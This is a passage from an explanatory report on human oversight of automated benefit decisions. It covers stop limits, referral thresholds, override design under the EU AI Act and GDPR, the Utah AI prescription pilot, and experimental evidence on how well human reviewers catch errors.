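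Returning to automated decisions is another state transition, and ISO/IEC point out that a transition may include a period in which the system adapts to changes in its surroundings. During this period, the backlog could set off the agency's alarm. If the system decides the 1,500 held claims together with 500 new ones, it will refuse about 400 in one day, even if every decision is correct. That exceeds the limit of 130 and triggers the hold again. The agency should release the backlog in batches or express the limit as a share of claims.

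### Knight Capital

In 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a software failure that an automatic stop could have cut short. The software was conventional, not AI. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped this function once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. The new software reused a setting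 that had once activated Power Peg.

On 1 August, orders with this setting reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which sent orders to the market without stopping. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

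After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when volumes were high. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, so technicians looked for the cause while it continued to trade.

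In one attempted repair, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and the eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

Going back to the previous version, a common response to a bad update, was unsafe here because that version contained the fault. Disconnecting the router would have been much safer, though it would have delayed some customers' orders. The SEC (2013) found that Knight needed clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it mistakenly traded on test data, and had responded by fixing only that problem. It paid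 $12 million to settle the 2012 case, the first that the SEC brought under its market access rule.

### The kill function in EU trading rules

EU rules that have applied since January 2018 require several of the controls that Knight lacked. They appear in *General Organisational Requirements*, and most have a possible equivalent in the benefits system:

| Duty of a firm that trades by algorithm | Possible equivalent at the agency |
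|---|---|
| Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately (the "kill functionality") | Recall every refusal letter that has not gone out |
| Disable the trading system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | Hold refusals after 130 in a day, until a named supervisor releases them |
| Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event | Alert the supervisor on duty within minutes |
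| Be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading, with arrangements for outstanding orders and positions | Pay urgent claimants provisionally and give their claims to caseworkers |

The EU's markets regulator told firms that the kill function does not have to be one button that cancels everything (ESMA (2017)). The function cancels only unexecuted orders. Knight's losses came from trades already executed, so a kill function would have limited them only from the moment someone used it. In a failure that fast, the automatic limit is more important.

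These rules are far more specific than Article 15(4) of the AI Act, which contains no times or limits. Specific rules are easier to write for one activity with common risks than for every high-risk AI system. But they do not guarantee uniform supervision. ESMA (2026) issued a briefing for national authorities in February because their practices had diverged in areas including pre-trade controls, governance and testing.

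### When should the system refer a single claim?

Most doubtful claims arrive while the system as a whole is working normally. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for when an automatic classifier should decline to answer. In the cost-based version in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier abstains when the expected cost of its answer is higher than the cost of abstaining.

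Let a wrong decision cost 1 and a review cost d. If the system is confident to a degree p that its decision is correct, deciding automatically has an expected cost of 1 − p. It should therefore refer the claim when:

1 − p > d, which is the same as p < 1 − d

With d = 0.02, the threshold is 98%. At 95% confidence, an automatic decision has an expected loss of 0.05. This is higher than the 0.02 for a review, so review is better. At 99% confidence, the expected loss is 0.01, so the system should decide.

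The hard part is choosing d. If a review costs €20, setting d at 0.02 implies that a wrong decision does €1,000 of damage. The agency might put the damage at €5,000 for a wrong refusal that could leave a family homeless, which raises the threshold to 99.6%. For a €200 overpayment, the threshold falls to 90%. A single threshold for all claims would treat these errors as equally serious. The euro figures are used only to assign caseworkers' time.

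#### How many caseworkers does the rule require?

Suppose 15% of the 10,000 monthly claims fall below the 98% threshold. The system refers these 1,500 claims to caseworkers, who need 500 hours to decide them at 20 minutes each. If each caseworker has 130 hours a month for this work, the agency needs about four caseworkers. In a month-long full outage, all 10,000 claims would take 3,333 hours and require about 26 caseworkers. The team in earlier examples, which can decide 400 claims a month, has the capacity of about one caseworker.

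Four caseworkers have about 26 working hours a day between them, and ordinary referrals take 25. During the three-day outage, they could decide about 234 of the 1,500 held claims. When the system returned, it would refer about 190 of the remaining 1,266 to them, which would take 63 hours to decide. With one spare hour a day, the team would need about three months to catch up. A fifth caseworker would reduce this to less than two weeks.

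#### What if the confidence or the reviewers are wrong?

Chow's rule works as intended only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that decisions it makes with 98% confidence are correct 98% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case.

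Separate thresholds would not help the parent whose payroll record is late. The system may have 99% confidence that the parent does not qualify, so it would not refer the claim under any threshold below 99%. A referral rule based on confidence therefore needs to be combined with rules that check the age and source of the data.

The simple rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get a share e of referred claims wrong, and their errors cost as much as the system's, a referral costs d + e and the threshold falls to 1 − d − e. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 98% to 93%. The system should then decide a claim at 95% confidence, because a caseworker would be no more accurate and would take 20 minutes.

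*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses a similar formula with different costs for the two kinds of error. It also gives a break-even cost for review, calculated as the saving from fewer errors divided by the share of cases referred. Suppose 180 of the agency's 300 monthly errors are among the 1,500 referred claims. If reviewers correct them all, review is worthwhile up to a cost of 180/1,500 = 0.12 per claim. If reviewers get 5% of the referred claims wrong, 75 errors remain and the break-even cost drops to 105/1,500 = 0.07.

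#### Learning to defer

Another approach is to predict how accurate the reviewer would be. In "learning to defer", developers train a referral rule on cases where they know the correct answer, the system's decision and the decisions of human experts. If the system is right on 90% of claims from self-employed people and caseworkers are right on 85%, Chow's rule with d = 0.02 would refer those claims, but a rule trained this way would not.

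Much research assumes that the reviewer is always available and equally good at any hour. Several papers from 2026 drop these assumptions. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), reviewers have limited capacity, so the cost of a referral varies with the state of the system. For the agency, d might be 0.02 on a quiet morning but much higher when another referral would delay an urgent claim. The paper's rule also learns from delayed human feedback on the cases it refers, but it gets no such feedback on the cases it keeps.

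*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how reviewers' performance changes as their workload accumulates, and accounts for this in each new referral. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates the result of the human review together with the automated part, so a referral does not count as a success merely because the system withheld a doubtful answer.

These methods need data that an agency may lack. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover missing records of experts' decisions, changes in their behaviour or limits on their availability. If half the experienced caseworkers left, a referral rule trained on their decisions would still refer claims as if they were there. The agency could start with Chow's rule, which is easier to explain and adjust, and use a learned rule only once it has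 reliable records of caseworkers' accuracy.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces trust in the system's stated confidence with a check against past cases. The agency would proceed as follows:

1. Set aside claims that the system was not trained on and whose correct outcome is known.
2. For each one, record how unlikely the system considered the correct outcome.
3. Choose a cut-off that at least 98% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
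4. For a new claim, keep each outcome, "eligible" or "not eligible", whose score is within the cut-off.
5. Decide automatically if exactly one outcome remains, and refer the claim if both or neither do.

The correct outcome will then be among those kept at least 98% of the time, provided the new claims resemble the past ones. The faulty transfer would break this condition. The guarantee also applies to all claims together, so the error rate among automated claims can be higher than 2%. If the system decides 85% of claims itself, up to 2%/85% = 2.4% of those decisions could be wrong. If it decides only 20%, up to 10% could be wrong. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) points to related methods, such as conformal risk control, for holding the error rate on automated cases to a chosen level.

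An overall guarantee can also hide very poor results for a rare type of case. Singh and colleagues tested conformal methods in 3,150 runs on 15 public datasets, including credit default, fraud and medical data. With a single cut-off for all cases, coverage of the rare outcome fell below 1% at worst, even though the methods met the overall target. Separate cut-offs for each outcome raised coverage of the rare one by an average of 61.7 percentage points. Combined with referral, they also reduced expected costs under realistic review budgets, but these calculations used assumed error rates for reviewers rather than results from real people.

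The agency could set separate cut-offs for groups such as people with several jobs. For a 98% guarantee, it would need at least 49 past claims from each group. With fewer, the method keeps both outcomes for every claim in the group, so it refers them all to caseworkers. That is a sensible fallback for unfamiliar claims if there are enough caseworkers.

#### Does the referral itself affect the reviewer?

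Simulations of referral usually assume that a person who receives a case decides it as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician worked through nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, three without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

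Without AI, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time on the conditions that the AI got wrong. Their accuracy fell to 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then failed more often to treat patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

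The experiment used written cases, and benefit decisions may differ. But the researchers knew which predictions were wrong, so the referrals were almost ideal, and the clinicians still made many mistakes on those cases. If caseworkers reacted the same way, a message that the system "could not confirm eligibility" might lead them to refuse more eligible people. The agency could instead state the specific problem, such as "the wage record is older than the reported job loss", which gives the caseworker something to check.

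## What must a human override allow a person to do?

A caseworker who sees that a wage record predates the reported job loss can help the claimant only if the software accepts a different decision and the agency lets the caseworker make it. Under the AI Act, the provider must build the means of override (Article 14), and the deployer must appoint people with the authority to use it (Article 26). Data protection law raises the separate question of whether a person's involvement is real enough to count.

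### Article 14(4), item by item

Article 14(4), in the European Commission's current text, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Item | What overseers must be able to do | In the benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Caseworkers know that payroll records can be six weeks late, and a supervisor can see refusals jump from 100 a day to 300 |
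| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | Training includes wrong refusals that experienced staff confirmed |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains whether "80" is a probability or a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A caseworker changes a proposed refusal to an approval |
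| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | A supervisor holds all refusals while existing payments continue |

Item (d) applies "in any particular situation", so a provider that let caseworkers change refusals only for small claims would probably not comply with it. Item (e) rules out a plain power switch if using it would also stop payments to people who already receive them.

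Item (b) is easier to satisfy on paper. An hour of training can make caseworkers aware of automation bias without reducing it, and only experiments on overseers can show whether the training reduces it. The contents list of the draft oversight standard prEN 18229-3, published by DIN, has separate clauses for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. The final standard may therefore require providers to supply test evidence as well as training material.

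### Four ways to intervene

The same contents list names four functions for intervention: disregard, override, reverse, and transition to a safe state. People often call all of these "overrides", but they happen at different moments and need different software. In their ordinary meanings, they might work like this:

| Function | Example | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | A caseworker ignores the eligibility score and decides from the claimant's documents | The form cannot be closed without a score |
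| Override | A caseworker replaces "refuse" with "approve" before the letter goes out | The system recalculates the claim overnight and refuses it again |
| Reverse | A caseworker withdraws a refusal already sent and pays the arrears | The housing office has already acted on the refusal |
| Move to a safe state | A supervisor holds every refusal after a faulty data transfer | The hold also blocks approvals |

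An override button can appear to work in a demonstration even if an overnight recalculation later reverses the caseworker's decision. Oversight includes constraints that the system cannot override, as VDE point out, so a caseworker's decision should stay in place until a person changes it.

Reversing a decision takes the most preparation, because other offices may have already acted on it. If the refusal also ended a family's free school meals and electricity discount, correcting the benefit record won't restore them unless the agency kept a list of every office that received the refusal and can send each a correction.

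### Three forms of oversight

The three forms of oversight in DIN's list determine when a person gets the chance to use these functions.

Retrospective review comes after a decision has taken effect, so a caseworker can reverse the decision but can no longer disregard or replace the system's output.

In alert-triggered intervention, the system refers a case to a person when an alert is triggered. For example, it might hold a proposed refusal because the wage record is out of date and refer the decision to a caseworker. The caseworker can then choose any option, but can intervene only when someone has written an alert for the problem.

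Continuous monitoring suits problems that are visible only across many claims. A supervisor who watches the daily count of refusals can stop them all when the count jumps. It is less suited to checking each claim, because the system decides 500 claims a working day and one person on an eight-hour shift would have 58 seconds for each. If alerts picked out 25 of those claims, the same person would have 19 minutes for each.

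An agency will probably need all three. It also has to apply the timing test for human review, choosing according to how soon the harm becomes irreversible. The headings have no separate category for approving every decision before it takes effect, but an agency could treat each proposed refusal as an alert.

### Two people for a face match

The two-person rule for remote biometric identification in Article 14(5) would apply, for example, when a stadium compares faces at its gates with photographs of banned fans. Either reviewer can prevent action by rejecting the match, so the rule makes it harder to turn someone away than to let them in.

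The rule does not cover a benefits agency that compares a claimant's selfie with their passport photo, because Annex III excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Police and border authorities may also be exempt, which would leave out many of the most likely users.

For the remaining systems, the draft standard has a clause on technically preventing the use of unreviewed identifications. One way to do this is to keep a match off the gate guard's screen until both reviewers have confirmed it. Instructing guards to wait would be weaker, because a guard who has seen the match will find it hard to ignore.

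The agency could voluntarily apply the same rule to refusals. If two people each spent six minutes reviewing every refusal, the 2,000 monthly refusals would take 400 hours, the work of about three full-time caseworkers. The agency might reserve the second review for households with no other income.

### What the deployer must do

The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so the Act does not specify a grade, a qualification or a maximum caseload.

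Many organisations point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough evidence, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A chart might show that a supervisor is responsible for a claims system, but not that the supervisor's account can hold refusals, or that anyone covers for them on holiday. A record of the supervisor holding refusals in a drill would be better evidence.

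Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk, as defined in Article 79(1) of the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The definition comes from EU product law and covers risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. The agency would therefore not have to suspend the system over every error, but it probably would have to if refusals tripled because of other people's wages. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authority.

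The Act lets the agency decide who orders the suspension. If only the director can do so, and the director is travelling, the letters go out anyway. A sensible arrangement is to let the supervisor on duty suspend the system at once and have someone more senior decide whether to restart it.

The law treats banks as having met their monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules for financial services, but they still have to appoint competent overseers.

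### Who is in control during a handover?

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines terms that designers can use to describe how a person takes over from a system. A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as the field that holds the decision on a claim. A span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. For example, a caseworker might have the controls for a single claim, and a supervisor might have the switch for all refusals. A caseworker whose span is too narrow has to correct 40 identical errors one at a time, but if the span is too wide, a trainee could stop every payment in the country by mistake.

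People can also control a system through functions designed for something else. A caseworker without an override button might enter a wage of zero to make the system approve a family's claim. The family gets its money, but the record is false and the agency never learns that the system was wrong. Frequent workarounds like this are a sign that the official override is missing or too slow.

A transfer of control changes who can operate the control points, and is separate from operating them. One party takes them over, which ISO/IEC call engagement, and the other releases them. If the system releases a claim before a caseworker takes it over, nobody is deciding it, and it may sit in a queue for weeks. If the caseworker starts work before the system releases the claim, the system may refuse a claim the caseworker has already approved.

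ISO/IEC note that uncertainty can exist on both sides during a transfer, and that engagement can include a confirmation. In the benefits system, the software could hold the claim until a named caseworker accepts it, show that name to everyone who opens the file, and alert a supervisor if nobody accepts within a day. The system must not be able to refuse the claim while it waits.

Handovers also take time, which ISO/IEC include in the cost of control, along with other resources spent and any effects outside the system. If a caseworker spends 8 of the 20 minutes per claim reading the file before deciding, the 1,500 monthly referrals require 200 hours of reading. Each claim that passes to a second caseworker at the end of a shift adds another 8 minutes. A short summary of what triggered the referral would save some of this time, provided the caseworker can still open the original documents.

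ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight. Even good controllability does not guarantee that oversight, because the ISO/IEC "controller" can be another machine, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires the overseer to be a natural person.

### From legal duties to design requirements

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 contains a test for whether a particular review was good enough. A draft law in Utah does, for medical AI. The state's AI office posted it on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises it. In a meaningful review, a licensed clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and can change or reject it. Five arrangements do not count:

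- reviewing only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it;
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more;
- treating the clinician's silence as approval;
- reviewing under too heavy a workload, or without enough time or information to judge the output.

The draft does not apply to benefits, but an agency could use it to turn its own general duties into requirements that someone can check.

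The screen should give a caseworker enough information to disagree with the system. At a minimum, it should show the reason for the proposed decision, the source and date of each record behind it, and what the claimant wrote. It should also show what will happen, and when, if the caseworker does nothing. For some claims, the caseworker could record a view before seeing the system's proposal, so that the agency has an independent opinion to compare with the proposal.

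The time allowed for review must be based on how long the task takes. If checking a refusal properly takes 15 minutes, then checking 2,000 refusals takes 500 hours and requires about four caseworkers. An agency with two caseworkers can reduce the number of refusals that need review, but it should not expect them to check each one in half the time. If time runs out before a caseworker decides, the refusal should remain on hold, because sending it would treat the lack of a decision as approval.

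A person who overrides an automated decision should have the authority that decision requires. For example, a caseworker should be able to replace a proposed refusal without a manager's signature, and the caseworker's software permissions should match the job description.

The AI Act covers protection from penalty less than the other requirements. Article 26 mentions authority and support, but not what happens to an overseer whose override is wrong. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further by protecting people who oversee automated systems at digital labour platforms from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. Member states had to transpose it by 2 December 2026.

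Without such protection, agreeing with the system may be safer for the employee. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The latter figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Although these were not real verdicts, they suggest that people blame a professional more for rejecting a correct warning than for making the same mistake without AI.

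Utah's draft could add to this pressure. It presumes that clinicians who act on a wrong output met the standard of care, unless the system displayed information that could reasonably have revealed the error. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, clinicians who reject a correct output get no such presumption. The draft does bar hospitals from making employment conditional on using a tool.

The agency can reduce the pressure not to override by judging each override on what the caseworker knew at the time. It should also review a sample of the refusals that caseworkers confirmed, because if managers review only overrides, staff who never disagree with the system will never have to explain their decisions.

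If confirming a refusal takes one click and replacing it takes a three-minute form, a busy caseworker has an incentive to confirm. Caseworkers should have to record a short reason for either choice, such as "employer confirmed end date by phone". The record should also contain the system's output, the data on the screen, the time and the caseworker's name. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but the agency should keep its records of these decisions at least until any appeal is over.

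### When does human involvement count in law?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a benefit refusal does. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Organisations that rely on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Public agencies are most likely to rely on a law that authorises automated decisions, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

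The legal effect of a caseworker's involvement therefore depends on when it happens. If a caseworker really decides each refusal before it goes out, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the system refuses the claim and a caseworker looks at it only after the claimant objects, the decision is still solely automated. The later review is a safeguard, and the agency still needs one of the three legal grounds.

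In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, so a reviewer's signature alone is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that produce scores for others to use. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but not the weight of each factor, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish,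 carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the bureau could avoid Article 22 because the lender made the refusal, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling makes it risky to describe a system as "only advisory". If a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the credit bureau's score, the score may already count as the decision. But the Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a low override rate can result from either careful agreement or routine approval. Of the 2,000 refusals that the benefits system proposes each month, 100 are wrong, so caseworkers who caught every error would replace only 5%. Caseworkers who replaced only 10 (0.5%) would have missed at least 90 wrong refusals. The agency needs an independent check of the claims to know how well caseworkers are reviewing them.

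In February 2025 the Court added, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A provider whose system cannot produce such an explanation for the claimant will probably struggle to give the caseworker one too.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the right as a list of permitted automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Organisations that rely on contractual necessity should check which wording is in force.

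### Utah's AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how human involvement can shrink in planned stages. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and clinicians handle anything that is not applied to the skin. Published accounts agree on the three stages but not on the details of the reviews. The table compares the company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), with ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

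| Stage | ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | One doctor approves every prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI issues prescriptions, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A doctor carries out the later reviews daily |
| After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | A doctor reviews a sample weekly |

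If prescriptions are reviewed weekly instead of daily, a patient could use the wrong cream for six more days, which is usually tolerable for acne. Once the AI issues prescriptions itself, the doctor can reverse a wrong one but can no longer replace it before it goes out.

Utah's proposed definition of meaningful review is demanding, and only the first stage would meet it. A system that prescribes without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, as Nolla does now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses that such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. But Utah can waive only its own rules, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the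 pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the software is a medical device that needs approval.

Nolla needs written approval from the state to move to the next stage, and must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks. These conditions are better than a fixed date, but even if 100 patients had no serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

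The agreement rate also depends on how the organisation counts it. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second doctor had reviewed the cases. The system would have met a 95% target only if agreement was counted after the second review. Doctors who see the AI's choice before making their own may also agree with it too readily.

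The benefits agency could copy the stages, starting with one in which every proposed refusal needs a caseworker's approval, but it would need a different target. Its system already gets 95% of refusals right, so it could meet Nolla's target for agreement and still wrongly refuse 100 people a month. The agency should also set a condition for returning to full review, such as a new data source or two wrong refusals in the same week of households without other income.

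## Do human overseers catch the system's errors?

Human overseers catch some of a system's errors, as child-protection workers have done in real cases. But in many experiments people follow bad advice, reject good advice, or both, so an agency cannot assume that its reviewers will be effective.

Review can fail in three ways. A caseworker can accept a wrong refusal, overturn a correct decision, or correct errors more often for some groups of claimants than for others. Reducing one of these failures can make another worse. For example, if managers warn caseworkers not to trust the system, they may overturn more wrong refusals but also more correct decisions.

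### Accepting wrong outputs

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a refusal based on an old wage. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

A hiring experiment shows how strongly people can follow a biased system. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications for the job.

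Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the simulated AI favoured no group. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

No single choice in this experiment was clearly a mistake, because the four candidates were equally good. Someone who checks one shortlist at a time therefore finds nothing to correct, and the bias is visible only in the totals. Lead author Kyra Wilson concludes that people accept an AI's biases unless those biases are obvious (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). However, the candidates were fictional, and recruiters might take more care when someone's job depends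 on the choice.

Other experiments have found much weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US general public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's recommendation. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among cadets. The rates may be low because participants had already committed to an answer. The experiment did not measure errors of omission.

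The clinicians in the referral experiment described earlier also chose the right treatment less often when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar result from 2020, in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

#### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that people can catch errors at work comes from a technical fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for risk, but the fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 referrals to see whether the workers had been misled.

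The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers investigated 66% of the cases it marked, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

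The workers considered more than the score, but they still investigated over half of the cases the system had marked by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons. Many of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and even a correct score is only a prediction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could look at the original records as well as the score, and because they had learned to decide cases before the tool existed. The study used past decisions, so it could not test either explanation. If experience was the reason, the benefits agency could lose this protection as older caseworkers leave, unless new ones regularly decide claims without the system.

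### Rejecting correct outputs

People also override systems that are more accurate than they are. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 528 people as job or loan applicants. They added numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. The professionals then each made 12 choices between two applicants, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality or a "fair" AI that ignored both, and knew which kind they had.

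Participants followed neither AI closely and were no more likely to follow the fair one than the generic one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias. But adding numbers is only a rough substitute for doing a job, and professionals may have relied on experience that would have been more useful at work than in the experiment.

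#### Judges and bail

Overrides by judges in a large US city had worse consequences. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases in which 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, and overrode 18% of the recommendations.

A judge may override a recommendation because they are more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm. To separate leniency from accuracy, the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. They then compared how many of the released defendants missed court or were rearrested.

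By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Overrides added an average of 2.4 cases of misconduct per 100 released defendants, and nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The more accurate judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they used information that the algorithm lacked differently. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

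The study's main difficulty is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers estimated this using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Without this method, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The judges had a single legal objective, to minimise misconduct while releasing most defendants. Overrides are harder to assess when officials may pursue several objectives.

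#### When do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

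The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. If people were better than the AI, the combination usually outperformed both. If the AI was better, adding a person usually reduced its accuracy. One group of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, with an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
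| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the results in the table, but the analysis did not test it. Results varied widely between experiments, and the experiments may not represent how organisations use AI. AI models have improved considerably since 2023, so AI is probably more accurate than people at more tasks now. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final decision will reduce accuracy more often than it did in these experiments.

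However, a later field trial found that child-protection workers could add to a good algorithm. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five people met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They could ignore the score but consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

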